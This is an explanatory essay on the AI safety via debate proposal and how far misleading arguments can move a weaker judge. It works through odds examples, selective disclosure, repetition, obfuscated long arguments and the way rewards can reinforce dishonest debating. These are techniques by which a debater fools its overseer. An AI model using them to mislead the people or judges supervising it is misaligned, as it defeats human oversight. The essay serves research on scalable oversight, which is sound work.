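# How far a persuasive but misleading argument can move the judge in AI debate

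## Debate, its judge and the transfer of acceptability

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to supervise AI systems whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and decides which of them is right. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model, and knows less than the debaters or is less capable.

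Debate addresses a problem that starts with how developers train today's models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. This works only if the people scoring can tell a good output from a bad one. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. They can't perform others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. Irving and colleagues were worried about harder tasks, where an answer's flaws are too subtle for a human to spot even with an explanation attached. The work of autonomous AI agents often falls into this category, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes it as very hard even for an expert to judge directly. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

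In debate, a second, equally capable system looks for flaws in the first system's argument. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), which announced the method, compares the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury. Jurors who could not do the science themselves may still be able to tell which expert has the better argument.

### The rules of the game

In the original version of debate, two debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks a winner. Each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss.

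Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may swing at every step because each debater supplies a fact the judge had not considered. The debate ends when one debater no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost. The debaters follow a single line of argument and leave out most of what bears on the question, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. Irving and colleagues defend this by comparing debate to Go. The best first move depends on every way the game could continue, yet one game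 between two strong players is evidence of which move was right. Similarly, a single line of argument chosen by two strong opponents can be evidence about all the lines they did not take.

Experimenters have changed many of the details. Most assign the sides, giving one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one. "Honest debater" and "dishonest debater" refer only to these assignments, not to what either debater believes or does. For example, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran debates between people about science fiction stories, and in at least one of them the honest debater lied, thinking it would help.

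Studies also differ in what puts the judge at a disadvantage. Michael and colleagues used information asymmetry, letting the debaters read the story but showing the judge only the short passages the debaters chose to quote. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave the debaters no private source and relied on a gap in ability, with a strong model arguing before lay people or less capable models.

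In AI research, "debate" also refers to methods in which several models discuss a problem and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) rightly distinguishes the two uses, since a panel that votes has no separate judge for a debater to mislead.

### Training method or aid to a decision

Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train models. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate. The hope is that a model trained against an opponent that tries to expose its errors will have learned to give answers that withstand such challenges.

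Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of training at Google DeepMind and describe it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One model acts as both the generator, which solves a mathematics problem, and the critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model then votes eight times on whether the solution is correct. The generator's reward is the share of votes it wins, and the critic gets the rest, apart from penalties for faults such as running over a word limit.

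Debate can also serve as a check at the moment of use, when someone wants a reliable verdict on a single question. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) treats this use and training as two ways of framing the oversight problem. Falling for a misleading argument in a single decision is one mistake, but in training it also rewards the debater, who learns to make that argument again. Such mistakes matter even more if developers base a safety claim on the training, as *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explores. Yet most debate experiments, including those of Carro and colleagues, use fixed models or human debaters and involve no training. They show how judges respond to the arguments debaters make now, which may be milder than those a long training run would find.

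### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Researchers test what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. Michael and colleagues, who introduced consultancy, assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. They also gave the consultant twice as much space for argument and quotation as each debater, so that judges in both protocols could read the same amount per round.

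Consultancy was designed as a worst case of RLHF. In both, a non-expert faces a single expert who may be unreliable, but in consultancy the expert is instructed to give the kind of misleading answers that RLHF may produce as a by-product. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person reasoning through a question with one AI system is also in something like a consultancy.

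Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledges this about its own comparison, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time by design. Sudhir and colleagues argue that a win for debate over consultancy shows only that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. The baseline also gets worse as the expert improves. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), earlier work with AI experts found that judges agree more with stronger consultants and are less accurate as a result.

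The forced split is useful, though, for studying misleading arguments. The sessions with a dishonest consultant show how an unanswered argument for a wrong answer affects a judge, and the matching debates show how much of that effect a reply removes. The comparison is imperfect because the judge in a consultancy knows the expert may be lying and can question it. Someone consulting a chatbot they trust would probably be easier to persuade.

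### How an argument passes on acceptance

Argumentation theory, the study of how people defend claims to one another in ordinary language, offers terms for what a debater is trying to do to a judge. Pragma-dialectics, a school that developed in Amsterdam from the late 1970s, treats an argument as an attempt to transfer acceptability. To defend a standpoint that the listener doubts, the arguer offers a reason that the listener is more likely to accept. The arguer is also committed, usually implicitly, to the claim that accepting the reason makes the standpoint acceptable. In *Argument Schemes, Topoi, And Laws Of Logic*, Wagemans (2010) calls this the acceptability transfer principle. A listener can therefore resist an argument by doubting either the reason or the transfer.

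A valid deduction leaves no room for the second kind of doubt. If every train on a line stops at the airport, and this train is on that line, then this train stops at the airport. Anyone who accepts both premises but denies the conclusion contradicts themselves. *Logic In The Pragma-Dialectical Theory* (2010) describes valid form as a guarantee that acceptance passes from premises to conclusion, which is full transfer. The conclusion must be at least as acceptable as the premises taken together. That does not make it certain, because a traveller who half trusts the timetable can only half trust what follows from it.

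Most arguments outside mathematics are looser. Prakken (2018), in *Argument*, gives an example of an argument from authority: Peter, a professor of economics, says that lower taxes raise productivity, so presumably they do. If Peter turns out to have political ambitions, the premises are still true, but they support the conclusion less. An argument from sign might conclude that an object is red because it looks red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on the object undermines that inference. For analogy, van Eemeren and Garssen (2019), in *Argument schemes*, give the argument that cameras will work in the Amsterdam metro because they work in the London Underground. A critic may accept that they work in London and still ask whether the two systems are comparable.

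In these cases transfer is partial, because the premises support the conclusion only to a degree, even if fully accepted. Some writers put a number on that degree. *Quantifying Support* (Black, 1991) treats acceptability much like a probability and gives each inference a "sufficiency" between 0 and 1, with 1 for a valid deduction. *A Formal Model Of Conductive Reasoning* (Selinger, 2014) uses a similar measure, the acceptability a conclusion would have if its premises were fully acceptable.

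An honest debater's task depends on whether the opposing argument is a valid deduction or something looser. Prakken distinguishes attacks on a premise, attacks on a conclusion and attacks on the step between them. The honest debater must find a premise to dispute if the argument is a valid deduction from stated premises. With a looser argument, the debater may have to concede every premise and persuade the judge that the step to the conclusion is weak, which is harder to show someone who does not know the subject. The theory does supply "critical questions" to ask of each type of argument. For expert opinion, these include whether the person is an expert in the right field, whether other experts agree, and whether the assertion rests on evidence. A judge who doesn't think to ask these questions depends on the honest debater to raise them.

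### What makes an argument misleading

A misleading argument is one that moves the judge further than its premises warrant. It need not contain a false statement or reach a wrong conclusion. For example, a debater can overstate weak evidence for the correct answer. An argument that cites a real but minor difficulty and moves the judge only slightly is not misleading, even if the debater is dishonest.

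In OpenAI's first debate experiment, an image classifier judged which handwritten digit an image contained. It was given only six pixels, which two debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing. The dishonest debater won 11.1% of the games even though every revealed pixel was genuine. Its successful lies clustered on particular digits, with a 5 passing for an 8 or a 4 for a 9. OpenAI suggests this happened because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, so when the revealed pixels fitted both a 5 and an 8, the honest debater could not point to the black gap where an 8 would have had a stroke.

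Language offers more scope for misleading a judge with true statements. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, give the example of two reports, one that a police officer was present when an attack began and one that he later died. A reader may conclude that he was the first victim, although neither report gives the order of deaths. They found that AI readers often accept such conclusions from truthful fragments, but also that sound evidence can produce similar patterns of response. A large effect on a reader's belief therefore does not by itself show that an argument is misleading.

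### Measuring a judge's susceptibility

Debate experiments seldom measure transfer. To measure it, researchers would have to ask judges how far they accept each premise, and how far they would accept the conclusion if they were certain of the premises. Most studies record only a verdict, sometimes with a probability, so any conclusion about transfer drawn from their results is an inference.

The most common measure is judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct. A judge can score well mainly because of what it already knew. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, the model GPT-5.2 chose correctly 84.85% of the time before reading a debate and 90.40% afterwards, so its final accuracy came far more from prior knowledge than from the debate. A gullible judge can also score well. Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the AI chooses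 to say. Because current models mostly choose the truth, this judge would be very accurate without providing any supervision. A judge who always approves will also look accurate when most of the answers under review are correct. Kenton and colleagues therefore track a correlation between verdict and truth that accounts for both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections.

The dishonest win rate seems to measure more directly how far a misleading argument moves the judge. In a two-answer debate with assigned sides it is just the error rate, but in consultancy it adds information. Judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues were 74% accurate with human consultants overall, but dishonest ones deceived them 40% of the time. With GPT-4 as the dishonest consultant, the judges went wrong only 13% of the time. This was because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers, not because the judges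 had become wiser, and the same judges rejected the right answer in 26% of the sessions where it argued honestly. A low dishonest win rate may therefore reflect a consultant who argues badly for wrong answers, or a judge who distrusts every consultant.

Sudhir and colleagues compare truthful and false arguments directly. Their agent score difference is the logarithm of the probability the judge assigns to an agent's answer when the agent argues truthfully, minus the logarithm of that probability when the agent argues falsely. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. It measures how much more an agent gains by arguing truthfully than falsely, which is what matters in training. It is a poor measure of how often the judge is fooled, since probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 give the same result.

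Shift is the change an argument or debate causes in the judge's verdict or probability. Measuring it requires asking for the judge's view beforehand. Carro and colleagues do this, and recruit roughly equal numbers of judges whose prior beliefs are right and judges whose prior beliefs are wrong. The average shift can be close to zero even when many judges change their minds, if as many switch from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so Carro and colleagues count reversals in each direction. Shift doesn't measure whether the premises warranted the change.

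A judge is well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that about 80% of the verdicts they give at 80% confidence are right. In Michael and colleagues' study, the average gap between confidence and accuracy in final judgments was 0.11 for human debates and 0.17 for human consultancies, and judges in every setting were overconfident when their confidence was above 90%. But a judge can be well calibrated without learning anything. Across judgments from every turn, debates between AI systems had the smallest gap, apparently because so many of the judges' probabilities were between 50% and 60%.

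Researchers hold three views about which debater has the advantage once both have spoken. The first, proposed by Irving and colleagues, is that a lie loses when challenged, because lying is harder than refuting a lie. The second is that a dishonest debater can hide a flaw in an argument so long that the honest debater cannot find it. The third is that the judge's predictable errors decide the outcome, so debaters who learn those errors can win without being right.

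## When partial transfer is enough for the dishonest side to win

Suppose last night's backup of a company's files failed, and a judge has to decide whether it succeeded. The dishonest debater, who has to argue that it did, points to a real 2 a.m. entry in the backup log. But the program writes that entry when a backup starts, and some backups never finish.

Let p be the judge's acceptance of the premise, that the log has an entry. Let s be the support the premise gives, meaning the probability that the backup succeeded if there is an entry. Logs sometimes fail too, so let b be the probability that the backup succeeded if there is no entry. The acceptability of the conclusion is then

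P(C) = p·s + (1 − p)·b

With p = 0.9, s = 0.7 and b = 0.3, this comes to 0.66. A judge who takes the log entry as proof in effect sets s to 1 and reaches 0.93. Both judges accept the premise to the same degree, so the gap of 27 percentage points comes from the misleading part of the argument.

The rest of the shift is legitimate. If the judge had thought a log entry as likely as not before the debate, p would have been 0.5 and the formula would have given 50%. Learning of the entry should raise that to 66%, even though the backup failed, because good evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer.

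All these numbers are made up to show the mechanism, as are the likelihood ratios in the examples that follow.

The honest debater's natural reply is to explain when the program writes the entry. If the judge fully understands, s falls to 0.7 and the judge ends at 66%, so the dishonest debater still wins. Attacking the premise instead is harder. The honest debater would have to cut p from 0.9 to about 0.51 to bring a judge who sees the entry as proof down to 66%. That would mean persuading the judge that a genuine log entry may well not exist, which would also be misleading. To win, the honest debater needs new evidence, such as an empty backup disk.

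The choice of formula can also change the winner. The model in *A Formal Model Of Conductive Reasoning* omits b, so the conclusion's acceptability is p times s, and an argument fails if that product is 0.5 or less. If p and s are both 0.7, the product is 0.49 and the argument fails, even though p and s are each above 0.5. Under the formula that includes b, setting b to 0.3 raises the conclusion's acceptability to 0.58, and the same argument succeeds.

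### The winning condition

A debate contains several arguments, which are easier to combine using odds than probabilities. A probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. Each argument multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The judge's odds shift by the ratio the judge perceives. In the backup example, the log entry should multiply the odds by about 1.9, but the judge who takes it as proof in effect multiplies them by 13.

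Say the judge starts at 50% and hears a misleading argument with a perceived ratio of 3. The wrong answer is now at 75%. A rebuttal worth 2 halves the odds to 1.5 to 1, or 60%, and the dishonest debater still wins. A rebuttal worth 4 brings the wrong answer down to 43%, and the honest debater wins. In general, the dishonest debater wins when

prior odds of the wrong answer × combined ratio of the dishonest arguments > combined ratio of the honest arguments

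where every ratio is the one the judge perceives. Prior belief matters a lot here. A judge who starts at 70% for the wrong answer and hears the same argument goes to odds of 7 to 1, so the honest debater needs a reply worth more than 7.

A rebuttal worth 2 can still correct the judge's mistake completely. If the evidence warrants a ratio of 1.5 but the judge perceives 3, removing the exaggeration halves the ratio and leaves the judge at 60%, where the evidence alone would have led.

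*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how large the effect is in practice. In its experiment, 369 people each judged one AI-written debate about a detective puzzle. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon or fallacious reasoning. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A shift of that size from 50% multiplies the odds by about 1.4. It would decide only close debates, where the judge would otherwise have given the wrong answer a 41% to 50% chance.

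The conversion is rough. The 8.6 points are a change in the share of judges choosing a side, which need not match the change in any one judge's confidence. The researchers also left the opposing speeches unchanged when they added the manipulation, so nobody pointed it out. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges.

### When refuting one point is not enough

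Irving and colleagues want judges to rule against a debater if any one of the debater's arguments is flawed, even if the others still stand. Short debates depend on this rule because it lets the debaters examine only the most contentious point. The rule makes sense for a chain of reasoning, which gives its conclusion no support once a step fails, but less sense for a collection of separate clues. Five independent arguments with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each raise a judge's confidence in the dishonest debater's answer from 50% to 88%. If the honest debater refutes one of them, the judge's confidence is still 84%.

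Irving and colleagues recognise the difficulty with combined weak evidence. They suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if that confidence is overstated. They also suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition. The logarithms of likelihood ratios do add, but the judge would still need to know how strong each clue is, and people often find probabilistic arguments hard to assess.

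They also proposed that a judge should automatically vote against a debater caught lying, so one successful rebuttal would decide the debate. Michael and colleagues point out that a judge can't always tell whether a debater has lied. In partial transfer, the debater may not have lied at all, as with the log entry.

### The closest existing model

Debate research does not seem to contain a model of a judge who misjudges how strongly premises support a conclusion. Kovařík and Carey (2019) come closest in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* In their model, each argument truthfully reveals one fact about the world, and the judge updates correctly on each fact but considers only a fixed number of them. When the facts are independent evidence, each one adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the judge's log-odds. Each debater therefore presents its N strongest arguments, where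 N is the number it is allowed, and the outcome depends on those arguments and the judge's prior belief.

The dishonest debater can win this game without misleading the judge about any single argument. Suppose the honest debater has ten arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the dishonest debater has three, each with a ratio of 3. A judge who heard all thirteen would be 68% confident in the right answer. But if each side may present only three arguments, the judge ends up 89% confident in the wrong one. The honest debater needs to present at least nine arguments to win.

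A more recent paper, *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), also describes a judge who adds up log-likelihood ratios from prior knowledge and from what the debaters say. The judge reaches the right answer if the debaters are more persuasive when they argue for it. This amounts to assuming that the winning condition favours the honest debater, and experiments have to test whether it does.

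### Verdicts and graded rewards

A verdict gives one side the win, while a graded reward gives each debater the judge's probability for its answer. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and the honest debater's case always multiplies the odds of the right answer by 4. The wrong answer ends at 20% if the dishonest debater says nothing effective, and at 43% if it makes a misleading argument that multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 3. Under a verdict, the dishonest debater loses either way, so training doesn't favor the misleading argument. Under a graded reward, it receives 0.43 instead of 0.20, so training reinforces the misleading argument even though the judge still favors the right answer.

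Training reinforces the net shift after any reply. Suppose the honest debater's case worth 4 is a rebuttal that it would make only in response to the misleading argument. That argument then lowers its own side from 50% to 43%, so a graded reward discourages it.

Kenton and colleagues use the share of votes as a reward, which is graded in this sense. Using a single vote would not necessarily avoid the problem, because judges are inconsistent. Irving and colleagues observe that noisy win-or-lose decisions can act like smooth scores. If a judge picks the wrong answer in 43% of similar debates, the dishonest debater's average reward is 0.43, even though each debate earns it either 0 or 1.

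How a graded reward is calculated also affects what it encourages. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, rewarded debaters with the judge's confidence in their side, and compared this with rewarding the logarithm or log-odds of that confidence. The debater trained on plain confidence beat the other two, which won 41% and 42% of their debates against it. Both of those beat a model trained only on which of two speeches had done better.

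The comparison measured who won, not which reward produces more misleading arguments, but the arithmetic suggests the rewards would differ in this too. An argument that triples a debater's odds raises the judge's confidence in that debater by 25 percentage points if it starts at 50%, but by only about 4 points if it starts at 2%. A reward based on plain confidence therefore gives a debater who is far behind little reason to mislead. A log-odds reward increases by the same amount in both cases, and a reward based on the logarithm of confidence increases more than twice as much at 2% as at 50%.

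There is still a good argument for graded rewards, which is that they can discourage desperate lies. A debater who expects to lose a win-or-lose contest has nothing to lose by gambling, and Irving and colleagues worry that lying may be such a gamble. For example, a debater whom the judge puts at 20% might have a lie that has a 30% chance of raising this to 55% and otherwise lowers it to 2%. If only the verdict counts, the lie raises the debater's chance of winning from zero to 30%. Under a graded reward, it lowers the expected score from 0.20 to about 0.18. Graded rewards do, however, encourage small distortions that reliably gain a few points.

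### Repetition and selection

The 88% figure assumes that the five arguments, each with a ratio of 1.5, are independent. If all five repeat one piece of evidence in different words, their combined ratio is only 1.5 and the judge should be at 60%. A dishonest debater could gain 28 percentage points by citing five news articles that all rely on the same press release. The honest debater has to show that the articles share a source, because disputing them one by one would not correct the overcounting.

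Selecting true evidence can be just as effective. Suppose a drug that doesn't work has been tested in twenty trials, and each trial has a 60% chance of a positive result if the drug works and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Each positive result then multiplies the odds that the drug works by 1.5, so a debater who shows the judge three positive trials raises the judge's belief that it works from 50% to 77%. But even with a useless drug, the debater could find at least three positive trials among the twenty more than 99% of the time. A judge who knew that the debater had picked three from twenty should stay at almost 50%. Kovařík and Carey make the judge in their model ignore this kind of selection.

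An opponent helps here, since the honest debater can show three negative trials and bring the judge back to 50%. If there were room for all twenty trials, the judge would typically see twelve negative results and eight positive ones for a useless drug, and would be 84% confident in the right answer.

A clever debater would also avoid showing only favourable evidence. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) analyses a single sender who chooses which data to reveal. The sender does well by claiming that things are better than they are and showing a large body of evidence that looks like what the claim would predict. In the drug example, the debater might show eight positive trials and five negative ones. This selection also moves the judge to 77%, and it looks like an honest record of a drug that works. Having more data to choose from helps the sender even if the data are no more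 informative.

Judges can defend themselves by being suspicious of what a debater leaves out. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) traces this sceptical inference from silence to economics papers from 1981. It works best when the judge knows what the debater could have shown, because a judge who has never heard of the other trials can't notice that the debater omitted them.

### Long chains

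In a long argument, small doubts add up. If an argument has 100 independent steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 37%. For the whole argument to have a 90% chance of being right, each step would need a chance of about 99.9%. A judge who checks the steps one at a time may find nothing to object to and accept the conclusion.

The honest debater has no single bad step to attack either. Long arguments can also hide an outright error that neither the judge nor the honest debater can find. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, but the fall to 37% does not depend on a hidden error. Irving and colleagues describe a related problem with simulations that involve chance. A dishonest debater could choose the random events so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. For example, it is unremarkable for one coin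 to land heads, but the probability of ten heads in a row is about one in a thousand.

Length can also be a burden for the honest debater. Kovařík and Carey consider a claim that is true only if many facts all hold. The honest debater must reveal all of them to prove the claim, while the dishonest debater only has to avoid helping.

### What a longer debate does

In Kovařík and Carey's model, a debate finds the truth if it has enough rounds for each debater to reveal every fact the answer depends on. If the answer depends on even one fact more than they can reveal, the result can be completely wrong. A dishonest debater can also use up rounds by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The honest debater then has to use one or more turns to explain the problem away.

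Longer debate can do harm once participants accept bad arguments. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) models two debaters who each hold a view on several propositions. Every argument rules out some combinations of views. For example, "p, therefore q" rules out any combination in which p is true and q is false. A debater whose combination is ruled out moves to the nearest one that remains. In the basic version, all arguments are valid, meaning none rules out the true combination.

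Handfield and colleagues then add a probability, α, that the debaters accept an invalid argument. Combinations that an argument eliminates never return, so debaters who accept an invalid argument lose the truth permanently, and later arguments can take them further from it. As a rough guide, if α is 5% and the debaters meet twenty invalid arguments, they keep the truth only 36% of the time.

When α is zero, accuracy is highest at every debate length if both debaters keep arguing from premises they accept to conclusions they reject, which forces them to revise their own views. When α is above zero, less argumentative strategies do better in long debates because they can reach a stalemate, and stopping is sometimes better than risking another bad argument. At high error rates, most debaters in the model do best by refusing to debate.

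The model describes mistakes in full transfer, since every argument either eliminates a combination or does nothing. It has no separate judge, and its debaters want to be right and to avoid changing their minds, whereas debaters in AI debate want to win. A debate judge can usually recover from a mistake if a later argument is good enough, so the permanent loss of the truth in the model is probably too pessimistic.

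For a judge who can recover, adding rounds helps only if the honest debater gains from the average exchange. Suppose each round brings new, independent arguments and multiplies the odds of the right answer by 1.1. The judge's confidence in the right answer then rises from 50% to 72% after ten rounds and 95% after thirty. If each round favours the wrong answer by the same factor, the judge becomes 72% confident in the wrong answer after ten rounds and 95% after thirty.

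### Why judges cannot just discount everything

A judge who knows that debaters exaggerate might give every argument less weight. This weakens honest arguments too, so the decision depends more on the judge's prior belief. Suppose the judge starts at 60% for the wrong answer, the dishonest debater's arguments multiply the odds of that answer by 3, and the honest debater's arguments divide them by 6. The judge ends at 43% for the wrong answer, and the honest debater wins. If the judge instead discounts the arguments by replacing 3 and 6 with their square roots, the wrong answer ends at 51% and wins. A judge who discounts every argument completely keeps their prior belief. Discounting only the misleading arguments would avoid this problem, but a judge who could identify them would hardly need a debate.

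*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol designed to deal with obfuscated arguments, and it has the same drawback. One debater, the prover, breaks its case into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. The prover must then identify a wrong probability and state whether it is too high or too low. If neither debater can locate a flaw, the estimator wins.

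The estimator can defeat even a correct argument by giving many subclaims slightly too low a probability. If a correct proof has 100 steps, all of them certain, and the estimator gives each one 99%, the probability of the whole proof falls to about 37%, and the prover can only object that each estimate is off by one percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore applies only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't change the conclusion. An honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover even without stability. The protocol errs on the side of rejecting good arguments, which seems right for safety but means that some true answers will lose.

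Stable arguments tend to have some redundancy. In one example of an AI system defending code it has written, the prover supplies enough tests that the code probably works even if the estimator doubts each test individually.

### Theories of argument strength

To judge how much of a shift is misleading, we need a theory of how far the judge should have moved. The odds calculations assume the Bayesian view that arguments are evidence and should be combined by the rules of probability. Some argumentation theorists disagree. Rast (2018), in *Towards a Model of Argument Strength for Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, distinguishes probabilistic theories from those based on acceptability, which need not follow the probability calculus. These theories also differ on whether several arguments for the same conclusion are stronger than one.

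The disagreement is large in practice. The table shows what different rules give for five separate arguments, each with a strength of 0.6.

| Rule for combining arguments | Combined strength |
|---|---|
| Count only the strongest argument | 0.60 |
| Combine pairs with 2x + 2y − 2xy − 1 | 0.84 |
| Multiply the odds, starting from 50% | 0.88 |
| Combine pairs with x + y − xy | 0.99 |

The scales differ slightly, because a strength of zero means no support under the last rule, while 0.5 is neutral when multiplying odds. Still, a judge at 88% after the five arguments is 28 points too high under the first rule and too low under the last.

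Rast doubts that adding arguments should increase strength in general, partly because a second valid proof of a conclusion is redundant. Counting only the strongest argument protects a judge from repetition, but it also makes five independent witnesses worth no more than one, which would discard a lot of good evidence in most debates. The rule that gives 0.84 comes from *A Formal Model Of Conductive Reasoning*. Rast objects that under this rule a bad extra argument can weaken a good one, since strengths of 0.6 and 0.2 combine to 0.36.

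Chains of reasoning produce a similar split. Rast argues that when a conclusion needs several premises together, the weakest premise determines the strength of the argument. By that standard, an argument that needs 100 premises, each with probability 0.99, has a strength of 0.99, whereas multiplying the probabilities gives 0.37. If the premises are independent, the product is the right estimate of how often all of them are true, so long arguments will easily mislead a judge who looks only for the weakest premise. Rast concludes that no single solution is justified outside a particular theory of knowledge.

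Prakken uses no numerical probabilities. An argument stands if someone can defend it against every counterargument. An attack on its conclusion or on a premise succeeds unless the attacking argument is weaker than its target. An attack on the step from premises to conclusion, called an undercutter, succeeds regardless of strength. If two arguments for opposite conclusions are equally strong, neither is justified and both remain defensible.

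In the backup example, Prakken's approach would treat the fact that the program writes the log entry at the start as an undercutter, which would defeat the argument from the log entirely. The Bayesian judge still gives that argument some weight and stays at 66%. Prakken's approach helps the honest debater more here, but it discards evidence that does make a successful backup more likely. It can also hurt the honest debater more, because an honest counterargument slightly weaker than the dishonest argument doesn't defeat it at all, whereas it would make a Bayesian judge less confident. When the arguments are equally strong, the judge in an AI debate usually still has to name a winner.

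## The view that lies lose when they are challenged

Irving and colleagues proposed that the honest debater usually has the advantage once both sides have spoken, because telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. They say experiments have to settle whether this holds for a given judge and kind of question. If it does, each debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Both might even give the same answer, since the original rules let each choose what to argue for.

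One reason to think lies lose when challenged is that a lie has to fit everything the opponent can point to. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. Each debater may reveal one pixel to the judge. In their example, Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to claim the animal is a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie, and the dispute narrows to a single pixel, which Alice reveals. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie when they played the game, but they ran no formal test.

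### One good reply to each move

In the more general argument, all the possible debates on a question form a tree that branches at every statement. The honest debater can force a win if every statement the opponent might make has at least one reply that still leads to victory. If the dishonest debater has ten options at each of three turns, there are 1,000 possible lines of attack. The honest debater must be able to answer all of them, but gives only three replies in the actual debate. The judge needs to understand only the point where the debate ends, not the whole tree.

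Some questions are too hard to settle in the turns available. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits this and can show why. Suppose the question is who wins a long board game, and the debate allows 100 moves. Alice says the game will last longer than that and plays to delay the end. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he proves her wrong. The judge has to be fairly strict about such admissions, because debate would be useless if a debater could always win by arguing that nobody can know.

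### What a weak judge can check in theory

Irving and colleagues support their claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the time or memory a computer needs grows with the size of the problem. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question. Alone, this judge can answer the class of questions called P. If an AI system supplies a solution to check, the judge can handle the class NP. Each further round of reply and counter-reply extends the range of questions it can answer. If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially, debate with perfect play can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

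They illustrate this by counting prime numbers. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but suppose Alice says there are seven. Bob asks her to split the count, and she says there are four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second figure. Alice then claims two primes from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and Bob disputes the two. She claims one in 9–10 and one in 11–12, and Bob disputes the first. Alice now has to say that either 9 or 10 is prime. She picks 9, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 3. Finding the lie took four splits. Doubling the range adds one more, so 40 splits would be enough for a trillion numbers. If Alice had given the right counts throughout, none of Bob's disputes would have succeeded.

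*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little the judge has to read. One debater writes down the output of every logic gate in a computation, and the other points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads only the pointer and that gate's two inputs and output, which comes to about 23 bits for a computation with a million gates.

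Both results assume that the judge is limited but never makes a mistake, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is false. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* points out that finding a flawed subclaim may be much harder than producing one, and obfuscated arguments rely on this difficulty. Irving and colleagues present PSPACE only as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in it, but the analogy shows that a judge's limited time and ability need not prevent debate from working.

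### The digit experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak for natural-language debate, so Irving and colleagues used their game with handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. In the debates, it saw only the pixels that the honest debater and the liar chose.

| Pixels revealed | Accuracy with random pixels | Debate without commitment | Debate with answers committed in advance |
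|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debaters were search programs that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge, so they played nearly as well as possible. This made the test harder than one with weak liars. In the version with commitment, the liar played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits, and Irving and colleagues counted the liar's best result.

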